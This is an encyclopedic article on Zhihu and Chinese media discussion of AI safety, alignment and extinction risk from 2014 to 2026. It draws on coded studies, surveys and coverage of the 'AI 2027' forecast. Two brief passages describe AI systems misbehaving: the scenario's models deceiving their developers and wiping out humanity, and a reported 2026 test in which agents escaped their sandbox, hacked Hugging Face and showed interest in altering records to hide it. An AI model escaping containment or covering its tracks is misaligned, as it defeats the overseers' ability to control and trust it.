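# Discussion of AI safety, alignment and existential risk on Zhihu

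## What is Zhihu, and what did its users fear from AI before ChatGPT?

Zhihu (知乎) is China's largest question-and-answer website. Its users have argued about the dangers of artificial intelligence since at least 2014, and their views range from dismissal to the fear that AI will take control from humanity or wipe it out. Many of them write software for a living or study computer science, so the site is one of the better places to see what technically trained people in China write publicly about AI. Researchers have seldom studied it. The only systematic evidence for the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 comes from *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021), in which two scholars based in Germany analyzed a hand-coded sample of 372 Zhihu posts.

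### The site and its users

Zhou Yuan, Li Shenshen and Huang Jixin launched Zhihu in January 2011. Its first question, according to Zhihu's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025*, was "How to properly use Zhihu". At first, newcomers needed an invitation or had to fill in a long application, and the founders courted experts. By the early 2020s the company had turned towards a mass audience.

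A user posts a question and others answer it, in a few lines or at essay length. The question and its answers form a thread. Readers vote answers up, and those with the most likes or replies rise to the top of the page. Zhihu's *2025 Annual Report* describes a ranking algorithm called TopicRank and a newer model that uses AI and readers' reactions to grade posts, raising credible ones and lowering poor ones. By mid-2026 the company was also using a large language model to check posts against outside evidence, according to Zhihu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Users can also publish articles in their own columns without waiting for a question, and a trending list ranks topics by measures such as likes and shares. Most questions attract few answers, while a small minority attract a great many. The answers come largely from people who write only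 occasionally, so different threads about AI may have few contributors in common.

Published figures for Zhihu's size conflict. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite a total of 220 million registered users for 2019, while a figure of 76 million for 2021 also circulates. The company's filings are a better guide. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Zhihu put its average monthly active users at 83.0 million in 2024, down from 105.3 million in 2023. It counts every mobile device that opens the app at least once in a month, adds logged-in visitors to the website and removes duplicates, so the figure includes people who read but never write. For 2025 and the first half of 2026, Zhihu called its monthly user base "stable" and gave no number. Paying members averaged 14.1 million a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *知乎2026年Q3财报* (2026), but membership is a poor measure of interest in arguments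 about AI because the company has built its premium library largely around short fiction.

It is also unclear who Zhihu's users are. Mao and Shi-Kupfer, drawing on user analyses from 2019 and 2020, describe most of them as technology professionals, computer science students and other highly educated people, and give a split of 53% male, 33% female and the rest unknown. Zhihu reported that about 73.2% of active users were under 30 and 59.6% were female in December 2025, but six months later its figures were 51.5% and 46.8%. The company calls its user base stable, so the difference probably reflects a change in how it counts or estimates. Neither set of figures describes the much smaller group that writes about AI. *知乎2026Q3实现营收6.59亿元* (杨, 2026) reports, from the company's results, that the number of long posts on AI in the third quarter of 2026 was 300% higher than a year earlier.

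Zhihu's moderators control what users can post, and the state oversees the company. In March 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, made app stores remove Zhihu for seven days, alleging illegal content and lax monitoring. In December 2021 the regulator's Beijing branch summoned the company over the unlawful release of information. Because the state can punish Zhihu for what its users post, the company has good reason to delete doubtful material early. An answer can be deleted, or stay up but reach almost nobody. Since July 2023, when Zhihu ended anonymous posting, each new answer has also carried the writer's account name. The easiest protection for writers is to censor themselves by leaving out sensitive material without being ordered to, as when someone summarising a foreign AI forecast drops its passages about China.

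AI itself is not a forbidden subject. The government's 2017 plan for developing AI listed popular science and guiding public opinion among its key tasks, and Mao and Shi-Kupfer note that paid commentators and public intellectuals post on Chinese social media to steer discussion. A reader can't be sure whether the writer of any one cheerful answer about AI believed it, was being cautious, or was paid to write it.

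### Terms of the debate

Zhihu users often use a few technical terms when they write about AI risk. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for this. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers more like the ones rated higher.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The popular blog Wait But Why (2015) contrasted it with narrow AI, which does one specialised task such as playing chess or planning a driving route. Chinese writers often make much the same distinction with the terms "weak" and "strong" AI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control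 over its future.

### A coded sample, 2014–2020

Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied how Chinese internet users discussed the ethics of AI and who led the discussion. They searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" on Zhihu and on WeChat public accounts, which media, firms and scholars use to publish articles inside the WeChat app. The search covered everything up to the end of 2020, and the oldest result was from November 2014. They found 1,123 threads on Zhihu, then removed duplicates, threads with fewer than three answers, single-sentence questions, and answers that were too short or off topic. This left 124 Zhihu questions with three answers each, for a sample of 372 posts, alongside 395 WeChat articles. For each post or article, they recorded the type of author, the setting, whether the author saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, and up to three reasons and three recommendations.

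The main results, in percent, were these:

| | Zhihu | WeChat |
|---|---|---|
| **Authors** | | |
| General public | 65.3 | 6.3 |
| Industry | 16.1 | 18.0 |
| Academia | 14.0 | 47.1 |
| Media | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| **Assessment of AI** | | |
| Risk | 38.7 | 27.1 |
| Neutral (mostly risk and benefit together) | 35.5 | 37.7 |
| Positive | 19.4 | 7.1 |
| None given | 6.5 | 28.1 |
| **Concerns** | | |
| Jobs | 11.7 | 8.0 |
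| Inequality | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Human autonomy | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Humanity | 9.1 | 10.3 |
| Bias | 4.7 | 16.1 |
| Responsibility | 4.1 | 18.1 |
| Privacy | 2.9 | 16.5 |
| Opaque systems | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| **Remedies** | | |
| Personal adaptation | 28.3 | 4.8 |
| Technical measures | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Law and standards | 15.1 | 31.2 |
| Responsibility shared among many parties | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| Company self-regulation | 5.7 | 9.9 |

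Zhihu writers judged AI more often than WeChat writers did, both favorably and unfavorably. Much of that gap comes from genre, because many of the WeChat articles were academic papers that addressed a philosophical question without judging AI good or bad. WeChat is also not a neutral baseline. *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2020) compared AI coverage on WeChat with that of *People's Daily Online*, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, in a set of 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018. Zeng, Chan and Schäfer had expected WeChat to challenge the official line, but they found the coverage on the two platforms similar.

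Mao and Shi-Kupfer's "general public" category includes everyone who was anonymous or unverified, or whose profile gave no informative description. Zhihu is popular with programmers, so some of that 65.3% must be engineers who had not filled in their profile, and the 16.1% for industry is best read as a minimum.

The sampling raises larger doubts. The authors found threads through Baidu and Sogou, two commercial search engines whose rules for selecting results they could not inspect. A thread with 500 answers counted for no more than a thread with three. The authors do not explain how they picked the three answers from each thread; if they took them from the top of the page, the sample leans towards what readers liked. It also excludes posts that moderators or the posters themselves had already deleted. The search terms may have skewed the sample too, since someone who writes about "AI ethics"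 is usually worried about something. Mao and Shi-Kupfer contrast the anxiety they found with surveys in which Chinese respondents appear enthusiastic about digital technology, but a sample gathered with the word "ethics" cannot show how common that anxiety was on the site.

After a joint trial on 20 items from each platform, the two authors appear to have divided the work, one coding Zhihu and the other WeChat. If so, any small difference between the platforms may be partly due to differences in how the two authors coded.

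### How common was the fear of a takeover?

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* lists his warning with similar ones from Elon Musk and Bill Gates. A Zhihu user asked how to view Hawking's claim from the standpoint of information science, in one of the threads that Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite. In such discussions people wrote of AI turning "hostile" or "evil", or simply "overtaking" humans. They referred to films and television (*The Matrix*, *Upgrade*, *Black Mirror*) far more readily than to scholarship. Authors on WeChat, however, frequently cited *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that did much to start the Western debate on existential risk. Before ChatGPT, the academic case for worrying about extinction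 seems to have reached China more through scholars' articles than through Zhihu.

Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that AI takeover scenarios were especially common on Zhihu before 2018. They give no yearly counts, so the evidence for a later decline is their own reading of the posts.

The paper's conclusions describe worry about "the future of humanity" as characteristic of Zhihu, and Mao (2022) repeated the point in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The figures support it only weakly. "Concerns for humanity" made up 9.1% on Zhihu and 10.3% on WeChat, and three other concerns were more common on both platforms. The category also combines the fear that machines will exterminate or subjugate people with very different worries, such as a robot nurse's lack of compassion or the isolation technology causes. Readers therefore can't tell from the published percentages how many Zhihu writers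 had extinction in mind.

Two details lend some support to Mao and Shi-Kupfer's emphasis on concerns for humanity. The 9.1% figure for such concerns on Zhihu leaves out some fears of an AI takeover, because worries classed under "human autonomy" often concerned a self-conscious strong AI that would manipulate people. The Zhihu percentages are also incomplete. Mao and Shi-Kupfer used nine categories of concern but discuss only eight, which add up to 90.7% on WeChat and 53.6% on Zhihu. They call jobs the "second" most frequent concern on Zhihu and never name the first. If the missing category is a catch-all, concerns for humanity make up about 17% of the identified worries on Zhihu and 11% on WeChat. That is a guess, and the safer conclusion is that fear for humanity was a steady minority theme on both platforms.

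### Weak AI, wages and silicon life

Users who knew the technology often answered fears of an AI takeover by distinguishing weak AI from strong AI. Existing programs were weak, each built for its own task. A machine that could seize power, as in films, would have to be strong, and nobody had built one. These users concluded that people still controlled the direction of development, and this belief lay behind most of the neutral assessments on Zhihu. The distinction is a sound reply to anyone who thought a chess program or a chatbot of 2016 was about to rebel. It is a weaker reply to forecasts, because it concerns only what exists now and leaves open whether strong AI will come and what would happen then. Wait But Why made almost the same distinction to alarm its readers, treating narrow AI as the first stage toward something far more dangerous.

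Many Zhihu writers saw the loss of work as a more immediate problem. Labour accounted for 16.4% of the discussion on Zhihu and 4% on WeChat, where it drew the least attention of any field. Most of those who raised it assumed that jobs would be lost and disagreed about how many new ones would appear. One user writing in 2020 was sure that AI benefits humanity as a whole but not necessarily each person, because automation concentrates wealth and the people it displaces may see their real income fall. Others weighed the harm to individuals against "progress of society", or looked forward to being freed from tedious labour.

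Marxist theory came up often in these threads. One answer from 2019 argues that AI can eliminate human labour, but that workers without wages cannot buy what the machines produce, so capitalists have an interest in keeping AI at a level "not too high or too low". If capitalists disappear, the writer continues, everyone will own the means of production, output will cover people's needs, and wage labour will end, though people may go on working because they want to. An elected body could manage the system, or AI could run it directly. The writer sees the danger entirely in who owns the machines, and treats direct management by AI as part of a good outcome without asking whether the AI would do what people wanted, which is the central question in alignment.

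Another view was that machines would replace people and that this was nothing to fear. In a 2014 thread that asked "Are you afraid of artificial intelligence?", a user replied that he was not, because what has to come will come. He argued that a civilisation that hopes to last 100,000 years and spread over light-years will most likely have to move from carbon to silicon, since the human body is too fragile for the journey. Mao and Shi-Kupfer discuss him under neutral views. That is defensible, but it makes the assessment figures a poor measure of belief in a takeover, since a person who thinks machines will probably replace humanity may not be counted among the 38.7% who saw mainly risk.

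### What users proposed to do

Only 14.2% of the 372 Zhihu posts, or about 53, proposed any remedies, compared with 63.5% of the WeChat articles. The percentages for individual remedies on Zhihu therefore represent very few posts. Personal adaptation, the most common at 28.3% of those 53, appeared in about 15 posts, and company self-regulation, at 5.7%, appeared in three. Mao and Shi-Kupfer infer that Zhihu writers had less trust in company self-regulation than WeChat writers did, but two more Zhihu posts in favour of it would have nearly closed the gap.

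The advice to adapt was mostly practical. One user told readers to keep learning and pick up some programming, quoting Sun Tzu on knowing yourself and your enemy. Another held that change is eternal and that humankind must adjust how it evolves. Mao and Shi-Kupfer see Chinese philosophical tradition in both comments, specifically Daoism in the second. One would also expect such advice from people who worry mainly about their jobs, since learning to program may help someone keep a salary but would not protect them from the hostile machines discussed in the Hawking thread.

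A few users came closer to what researchers now call alignment. Technical measures made up 17% of the remedies, or about nine posts. The users who proposed them wanted engineers to build ethics into a system's design and watch continually for errors and accidents. In a 2015 thread about why AI should be kind, one of them proposed designing AI around a particular society's order of ethical priorities. In 2019, another user asked whether AI research needed forbidden zones like those in genetics, to keep anyone from creating a strong AI with human-like emotions.

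## How were alignment research and the extinction warnings of 2023 received?

In 2023 several of the best-known people in AI warned that it could lead to human extinction, and OpenAI set up a team to keep future systems under control. Mao and Shi-Kupfer's sample of Zhihu posts stops in 2020. The Chinese reactions below all come from outside Zhihu: a survey, newspapers, essays and an argument on an English-language forum. They show which arguments people in China were making, but not how Zhihu users responded to the warnings or to OpenAI's team.

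### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported on the early signatories. Some researchers and engineers in mainland China and Hong Kong signed too. One of them, quoted in South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, wanted big companies to coordinate better but did not agree with everything in the letter. Leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause, according to China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023).

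In a survey of 566 people in China, reported in the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), about 33% wanted some kind of pause, 31% opposed one and 30% thought it would have no effect. Supporters cited loss of control over AI, unemployment and even the enslavement of humanity. Opponents said that the benefits outweighed the harms, or that nobody would really stop.

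Many of those who opposed a pause still wanted regulation. Among respondents who worked on large models, 45.7% opposed the pause, but 81.4% supported mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in services to society, as did 90.8% of all respondents. Rules in general are easier to endorse than a pause with obvious drawbacks. An anonymous online questionnaire also cannot represent Chinese opinion as a whole. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the survey's four authors, had also signed the letter.

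### Hinton and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google. He gave his age as one reason, but Brown writes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence relates to people. He now thought it was time to confront AI's existential dangers.

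At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Yi Zeng and the Tsinghua University researchers Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan among more than 370 signatories. Zeng gave his reasons in a briefing to the UN Security Council, saying "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026).

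Some senior Chinese scientists had worried about controlling AI well before these warnings. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces the views of Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, back to a 2015 article about machines that might surpass the human brain. Huang hoped for a good outcome but wrote that people might meet either "angels or devils". He signed the pause letter, but in 2025 he argued for building stronger defences instead of slowing AI down.

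Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, was more worried about existing systems. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks were unreliable and hard to explain, which is a different problem from a machine seizing power. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

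### What was alignment for?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team to work out how to align AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. That November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. The state-run Global Times quoted a Chinese social media user who joked that a time traveller had arranged the dismissal to buy humanity time. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) recounts that the superalignment team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and that the team came to an end.

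An AI practitioner published GPT-4's summary of an essay by the philosopher Liu Yongmou, along with a reply, in *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*. According to the summary, Liu suspected that the boardroom conflict had been a publicity stunt and doubted that alignment could work. He argued that people disagree about values and change them over time, so it is unclear what a machine should align with. He also feared that people would end up adapting to machines' rules, and wanted humans alone to make rules and to halt dangerous lines of development. In *Value alignment is a pseudo concept*, a critique from the research institute of the technology company Tencent, Wang Huanchao likewise objected that humanity is not a single subject.

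The practitioner agreed that people must make the rules, but worried that the rule-makers might be confused. The reply sets out six levels of alignment, from programs that follow hand-written rules to a superhuman mind that would have to explain itself to people. Reducing a chatbot's false statements and getting it to reason both count as alignment on this scale, so alignment is partly a way to make models more useful. The practitioner instead saw RLHF as a restraint that OpenAI had put on GPT-4 to avoid responsibility for its answers, and thought it had somewhat weakened the model's abilities. The reply treats superhuman AI as close to science fiction and places superalignment at the level of human-like reasoning, although OpenAI had meant it for systems well beyond that level.

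Chinese laboratories were also using RLHF by 2023. The safety tests they described publicly dealt mainly with truthfulness and toxic content, not dangerous capabilities, according to Concordia AI's *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023).

### Did the warnings hold people's attention?

In April 2023 Lao Mein, writing from China, posted *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* on LessWrong, an English-language forum where people have long debated AI risk. Lao Mein thought that Chinese work on AI safety depended too heavily on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that many Chinese people find its ideals naive or even repellent. According to the post, they did not find AI risk itself strange, but would talk about it, think it over briefly and "then mostly forget". Lao Mein's coworkers called the problem interesting and said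 they might work on it if a company paid well.

One commenter objected that the post offered almost no evidence. Another, who had not lived in China since 2015, said they knew many young Chinese people with altruistic values. This commenter had also given an interview about AI safety to the magazine *Sanlian Lifeweek*, and said it drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. A few readers had then got in touch to ask about AI safety or effective altruism.

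## Why do some users take forecasts of AI takeover seriously while others dismiss them?

On 4 April 2025 a Zhihu user asked what others thought of the "AI 2027" predictions by a former OpenAI researcher. The thread drew at least 36 answers, 238 followers and 155,480 views, and by 7 April Zhihu had accepted it as a trending post and locked it. It is the best-documented Zhihu argument about an AI takeover, though the record comes from a single source, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), a LessWrong post that reviews nine Chinese responses to the forecast from its first few days. The post summarises the positions in the thread and names several users, but it doesn't count how many answers took each side.

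The forecast came from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research until its systems surpass the best human researchers in 2027. Chinese spies steal the company's secrets. OpenBrain's engineers discover that their models are starting to deceive them, but the race with China makes it hard to stop. In one ending, the race goes on and AI wipes out humanity with a bioweapon. In the other, a small American committee aligns its AI just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

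### The positions in the thread

Hu Yiming placed the forecast within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" that Hu associated with people around OpenAI. The name probably refers to the idea that the United States should get to AGI first through an effort like the one that built the atomic bomb. Hu accepted that AI might advance quickly but questioned the scenario's assumptions about how hard alignment is. It is unclear from the LessWrong analysis whether Hu thought alignment would be easier or harder than the scenario assumes. If it is easier, the ending in which everyone dies becomes less likely, but if it is harder, even the happier ending is too hopeful, because it depends on a committee solving alignment in a hurry.

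Hu also warned against developing AGI as closed technology, which outsiders cannot inspect. Hu objected to the scenario's treatment of China too, especially over semiconductors. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in the scenario's summary, reposted in *AI2027*, China falls behind largely because it lacks computing power. A reader in Washington could easily take that as a reason to keep the restrictions.

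Zhang Shengwu doubted that events would unfold as neatly as the forecast described. Zhang thought it did not fully account for how political instability between countries and the behaviour of the people involved could change the timetable and the prospects for alignment.

Two other users, Trisimo Cui Simo and Zhao Ling, dismissed it altogether as "semi-science fiction". They suggested that it might be an attempt to sway US policy and was not a genuine technical forecast.

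Arima Kana took "AI 2027" more seriously, though still critically, because some of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had come true. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published a year-by-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledges errors in that forecast but calls it a "basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-authored "AI 2027", so he is hardly neutral. Kokotajlo's record is still a fair reason to listen to him on how fast AI will improve. It is a much weaker guide to whether superhuman AI would turn against people, because no forecast about that has yet been tested.

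Many users were angry that China appeared as the antagonist. One asked why former OpenAI people hated China when, by this user's figure, Chinese immigrants made up 28% of OpenAI. Some called on the Chinese government to take a harder line with the United States or to "reunite with Taiwan".

### Which objections bear on the risk?

Hu's doubt about alignment bears most directly on whether the danger is real, because the scenario ends in extinction only if alignment fails and the AI's developers don't fix it in time. Evidence on part of this came a year later, in July 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a test of hacking skill. Without being told to by any human, some of them escaped their restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* adds that, according to the evaluation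 group METR, at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering their own records to cover their tracks. The incident makes "semi-science fiction" a poor answer to the part of the scenario in which models evade and deceive their developers, though an escape of this kind is still far from seizing power.

Zhang Shengwu mostly objects to the forecast's timing and its account of how events unfold. A war or a chip shortage might delay superhuman AI by years without solving the alignment problem. Human factors could matter more, since which of the forecast's two endings occurs depends on whether people decide to slow down.

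*AI 2027* has been accused of trying to influence Washington. A footnote to the scenario, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, denies this in part, stating that the writers are not mixing prediction with recommendation and hope that what they depict will not happen. A related argument in their defense is that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety. The critic SE Gyges replied that leaving shows he disagreed with the company about something serious, but that he may still share most of its assumptions. The scenario did reach the White House, according to US Vice President JD Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it.

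Even if Cui and Zhao were right about the purpose, the forecast could still be correct. It could also be sincere, because people who believe in a danger usually want governments to act on it. Motive matters more where readers have to take the authors' word for something. Manuel, in *AI 2027*, quotes the authors' list of what informed the scenario. It includes trends and war games, which others can examine, and "experience at OpenAI", which they mostly cannot. Arima Kana and the users who suspected propaganda were in a sense all judging the forecast by its authors, but they disagreed about how far to trust them.

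The complaint about China's role is largely separate from the question of control. In the scenario the Chinese AI betrays its makers too, so a fairer portrait of China would not make either system safe. But fear of China is a large part of why the American company finds it hard to slow down, and that pressure is weaker if China is not racing. The LessWrong analysts cite assessments from late 2024 and early 2025 that found no solid proof of a Chinese race to AGI. Private companies led the work, and officials concentrated on practical uses. Users who called the scenario biased could therefore have challenged one of its main assumptions on factual grounds, although American companies would still have raced one another.

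### Did readers elsewhere take the forecasts seriously?

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) is a broader study that covers "AI 2027" and three other Western essays. It analyzes 61 mainland Chinese sources, including WeChat accounts, financial news sites and Zhihu. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the work as a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the magazine AI Frontiers published it in May 2026.

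All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years. "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. The fourth is "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Kahn described it as a warning about AI's imminent risks and thought its remedies more valuable than its warnings (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, 2026). Duff found six Chinese articles on "Superintelligence Strategy", 13 on "Situational Awareness" and more than 20 on each of the other two.

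About 85% of the sources were neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay they covered. Duff reads this as "serious, sympathetic engagement", and some of the coverage fits that description. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay within a day and called him "gentle and elegant", even though Amodei supports restricting chip exports to China and treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. But an article that translates a forecast without comment also counts as neutral, even if its writer thought the forecast absurd. The 85% figure is better evidence that Chinese outlets did not ridicule these essays than that they agreed with them.

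The most engaged discussions were on Zhihu. Threads about "AI 2027" reached nearly 200,000 views, and threads about Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. One user compared humanity to people in the back of a car discussing where to eat, unaware that "the front of the car has already broken off the cliff". Few remarks on record from Zhihu are as alarmed as this one. Duff does not say how many users shared this alarm, and the percentages cover all the platforms, so they can't be applied to Zhihu alone. The view counts don't show this either, because they also include people who thought the forecasts ridiculous.

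### What Chinese articles left out

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of Duff's sources mentioned it. It came up in 60% of the articles on "AI 2027" (roughly a dozen) and 18% of those on "The Adolescence of Technology" (roughly four), with a little over 20 articles on each essay.

The cuts ranged from a word to an entire storyline. A headhunting firm's translation of Amodei's essay changed "CCP" to "large state entities". The financial site Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) published a nearly complete translation that left out the paragraph singling out the Party as a threat but kept his general discussion of authoritarian misuse. AI Era's article on "AI 2027" appeared within a day of the forecast, on WeChat and then on Sina Finance and The Paper, a state-run news site. Its timeline omits China entirely, though it runs from the world's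 most expensive AI in late 2025 to an AI consolidating power in December 2027.

Other writers found ways around the problem. One blogger, Liu Wei, covered the theft of American models and the betrayal by China's own AI, but called China by a nickname, "East Big" (东大). A post on the programmers' site Juejin included the race and even Taiwan under the title "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". The LessWrong analysts think the science fiction label protected its author. The post had 24 views two weeks later.

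Much of this coverage was probably copied. Several articles contain the same mistake as AI Era's headline, which gives the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71. At least one of them also leaves out China, so one editor's decision at AI Era may explain several of the omissions.

Both studies suggest self-censorship. The "AI 2027" website was open to readers in China without special software, and Duff found that all four essays were too. Some Chinese writers discussed the sensitive passages openly. A state order to suppress the subject would probably have blocked the originals and produced more uniform articles, so individual writers and editors were more likely protecting their accounts. The LessWrong analysts add that the posts had small audiences, and that censors care most about material that could mobilise large numbers of people. Duff also suggests that readers of technology news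 may simply prefer technology to geopolitics.

This is still an inference, because neither study quotes an editor explaining a cut, and the LessWrong analysts allow that publishers or officials may have given instructions in AI Era's case. Duff also draws on their post, so the two studies are not fully independent. In a later example, from September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, blogged that AI might lead to communism, then broke off, saying he was worried about getting past the censors. Irene Zhang translated the passage in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026).

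Omitting the race also removes much of the explanation for why the company in "AI 2027" hands more and more power to a machine it has reason to distrust. That makes the story easier for Chinese readers to dismiss as fiction.

Users in the Zhihu thread spoke much more frankly, arguing about the race, chip controls and the merits of open and closed development. They also referred to Aschenbrenner, Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. The LessWrong analysts found only one full Chinese translation, with 105 views, and concluded that users were probably reading the English original. Those readers would have read the reason for the race, along with a portrayal of their country that many found insulting.

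This frankness probably had limits. A Chinese user risks little by complaining that Americans vilify China or by demanding a tougher foreign policy. The scenario also includes a coup, a democratic revolution and a Chinese AI that betrays the Party's interests, but the analysts report no answers that discuss them. Users may have had no interest in these events, avoided discussing them, or posted answers that moderators removed.

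### Zhihu in September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning caused widespread alarm in the West, and Chinese outlets covered it quickly and at length. A Global Times article, translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), reported the fear that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity. 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) listed similar warnings from seven insiders, under a line asking whether talk of an AI doomsday was alarmist. In 华尔街见闻's *浏览破亿！Anthropic对齐负责人亲认：十年内AI灭绝人类概率超10%*, AI Era translated much of Coxon's post and dramatized a statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger had written that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which AI Era described as admitting that it had built a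 monster without even a rope to hold it.

Some of this coverage still mentioned China. 尹 (2026), in *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职*, kept Coxon's concern that competition, including from new Chinese rivals, made compromises on safety almost unavoidable. This concern is easier to publish than Amodei's passages on the Party because China appears in it as one more competitor.

The evidence about Zhihu itself is one observer's impression. Irene Zhang, who writes for the English-language newsletter ChinaTalk, found that China regarded the Coxon affair sceptically. She describes an overwhelmingly supportive response on Zhihu and the social media app Xiaohongshu to a blog post by Liu Shengyu, which had gone viral that month. Liu wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared the prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Users called Anthropic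 "techno-fascist" and dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism. Zhang thinks Chinese technologists are beginning to see the American AI community as motivated only by hostility to China.

She names no Zhihu thread, gives no counts, and groups Zhihu with Xiaohongshu and the blog's comments. The users were also replying to a post about who should control AI, which would tend to attract people who already disliked Anthropic. Their view was close to an official one. ChinaTalk reported that on 30 August a commentary channel under the state broadcaster CCTV had accused Anthropic of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue. But the channel held that Anthropic sincerely believes its own standards are the world's, and that this lack of self-doubt is the greatest danger.

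Liu did not doubt that AI would become extremely powerful. He expected it to match his own specialised programming within six months to a year, and he kept working on it because rival companies would build it anyway. He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for a tiny minority and leave everyone else with feeble versions, and he wanted to prevent this by making the most advanced systems open and cheap.

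## How does the debate differ from Western online debate?

While some Zhihu users mocked Anthropic in September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation post set off an "online panic" in the West, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. No known study has compared Zhihu with a Western site using the same method over the same period. The comparisons below therefore combine samples from different years with journalists' impressions, and support only rough conclusions.

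### How much worry do people voice?

The best historical evidence on the Western side comes from Reddit. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) covers 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits, Reddit's topic-based communities, posted between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. The researchers had ChatGPT label each comment positive, neutral or negative. When they compared 200 of its labels with their own, agreement was 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it mislabelled a good many.

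On Reddit, negative comments outnumbered positive ones in r/technology, r/Futurology and r/slatestarcodex, a community centered on Scott Alexander's writing. Positive comments were more common in r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI and r/singularity, and r/singularity supplied the most comments of any community.

The early Zhihu posts came from a search for AI ethics, while the Reddit comments came from searches for general terms such as "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI", so the fact that 38.7% of those Zhihu posts presented AI mainly as a risk doesn't show that Zhihu is more pessimistic than Reddit. Negative comments also don't always express worry. Qi and colleagues quote one that calls AI "just another marketing buzzword", whose writer doubted that GPT-4 understood anything and so had little reason to fear it.

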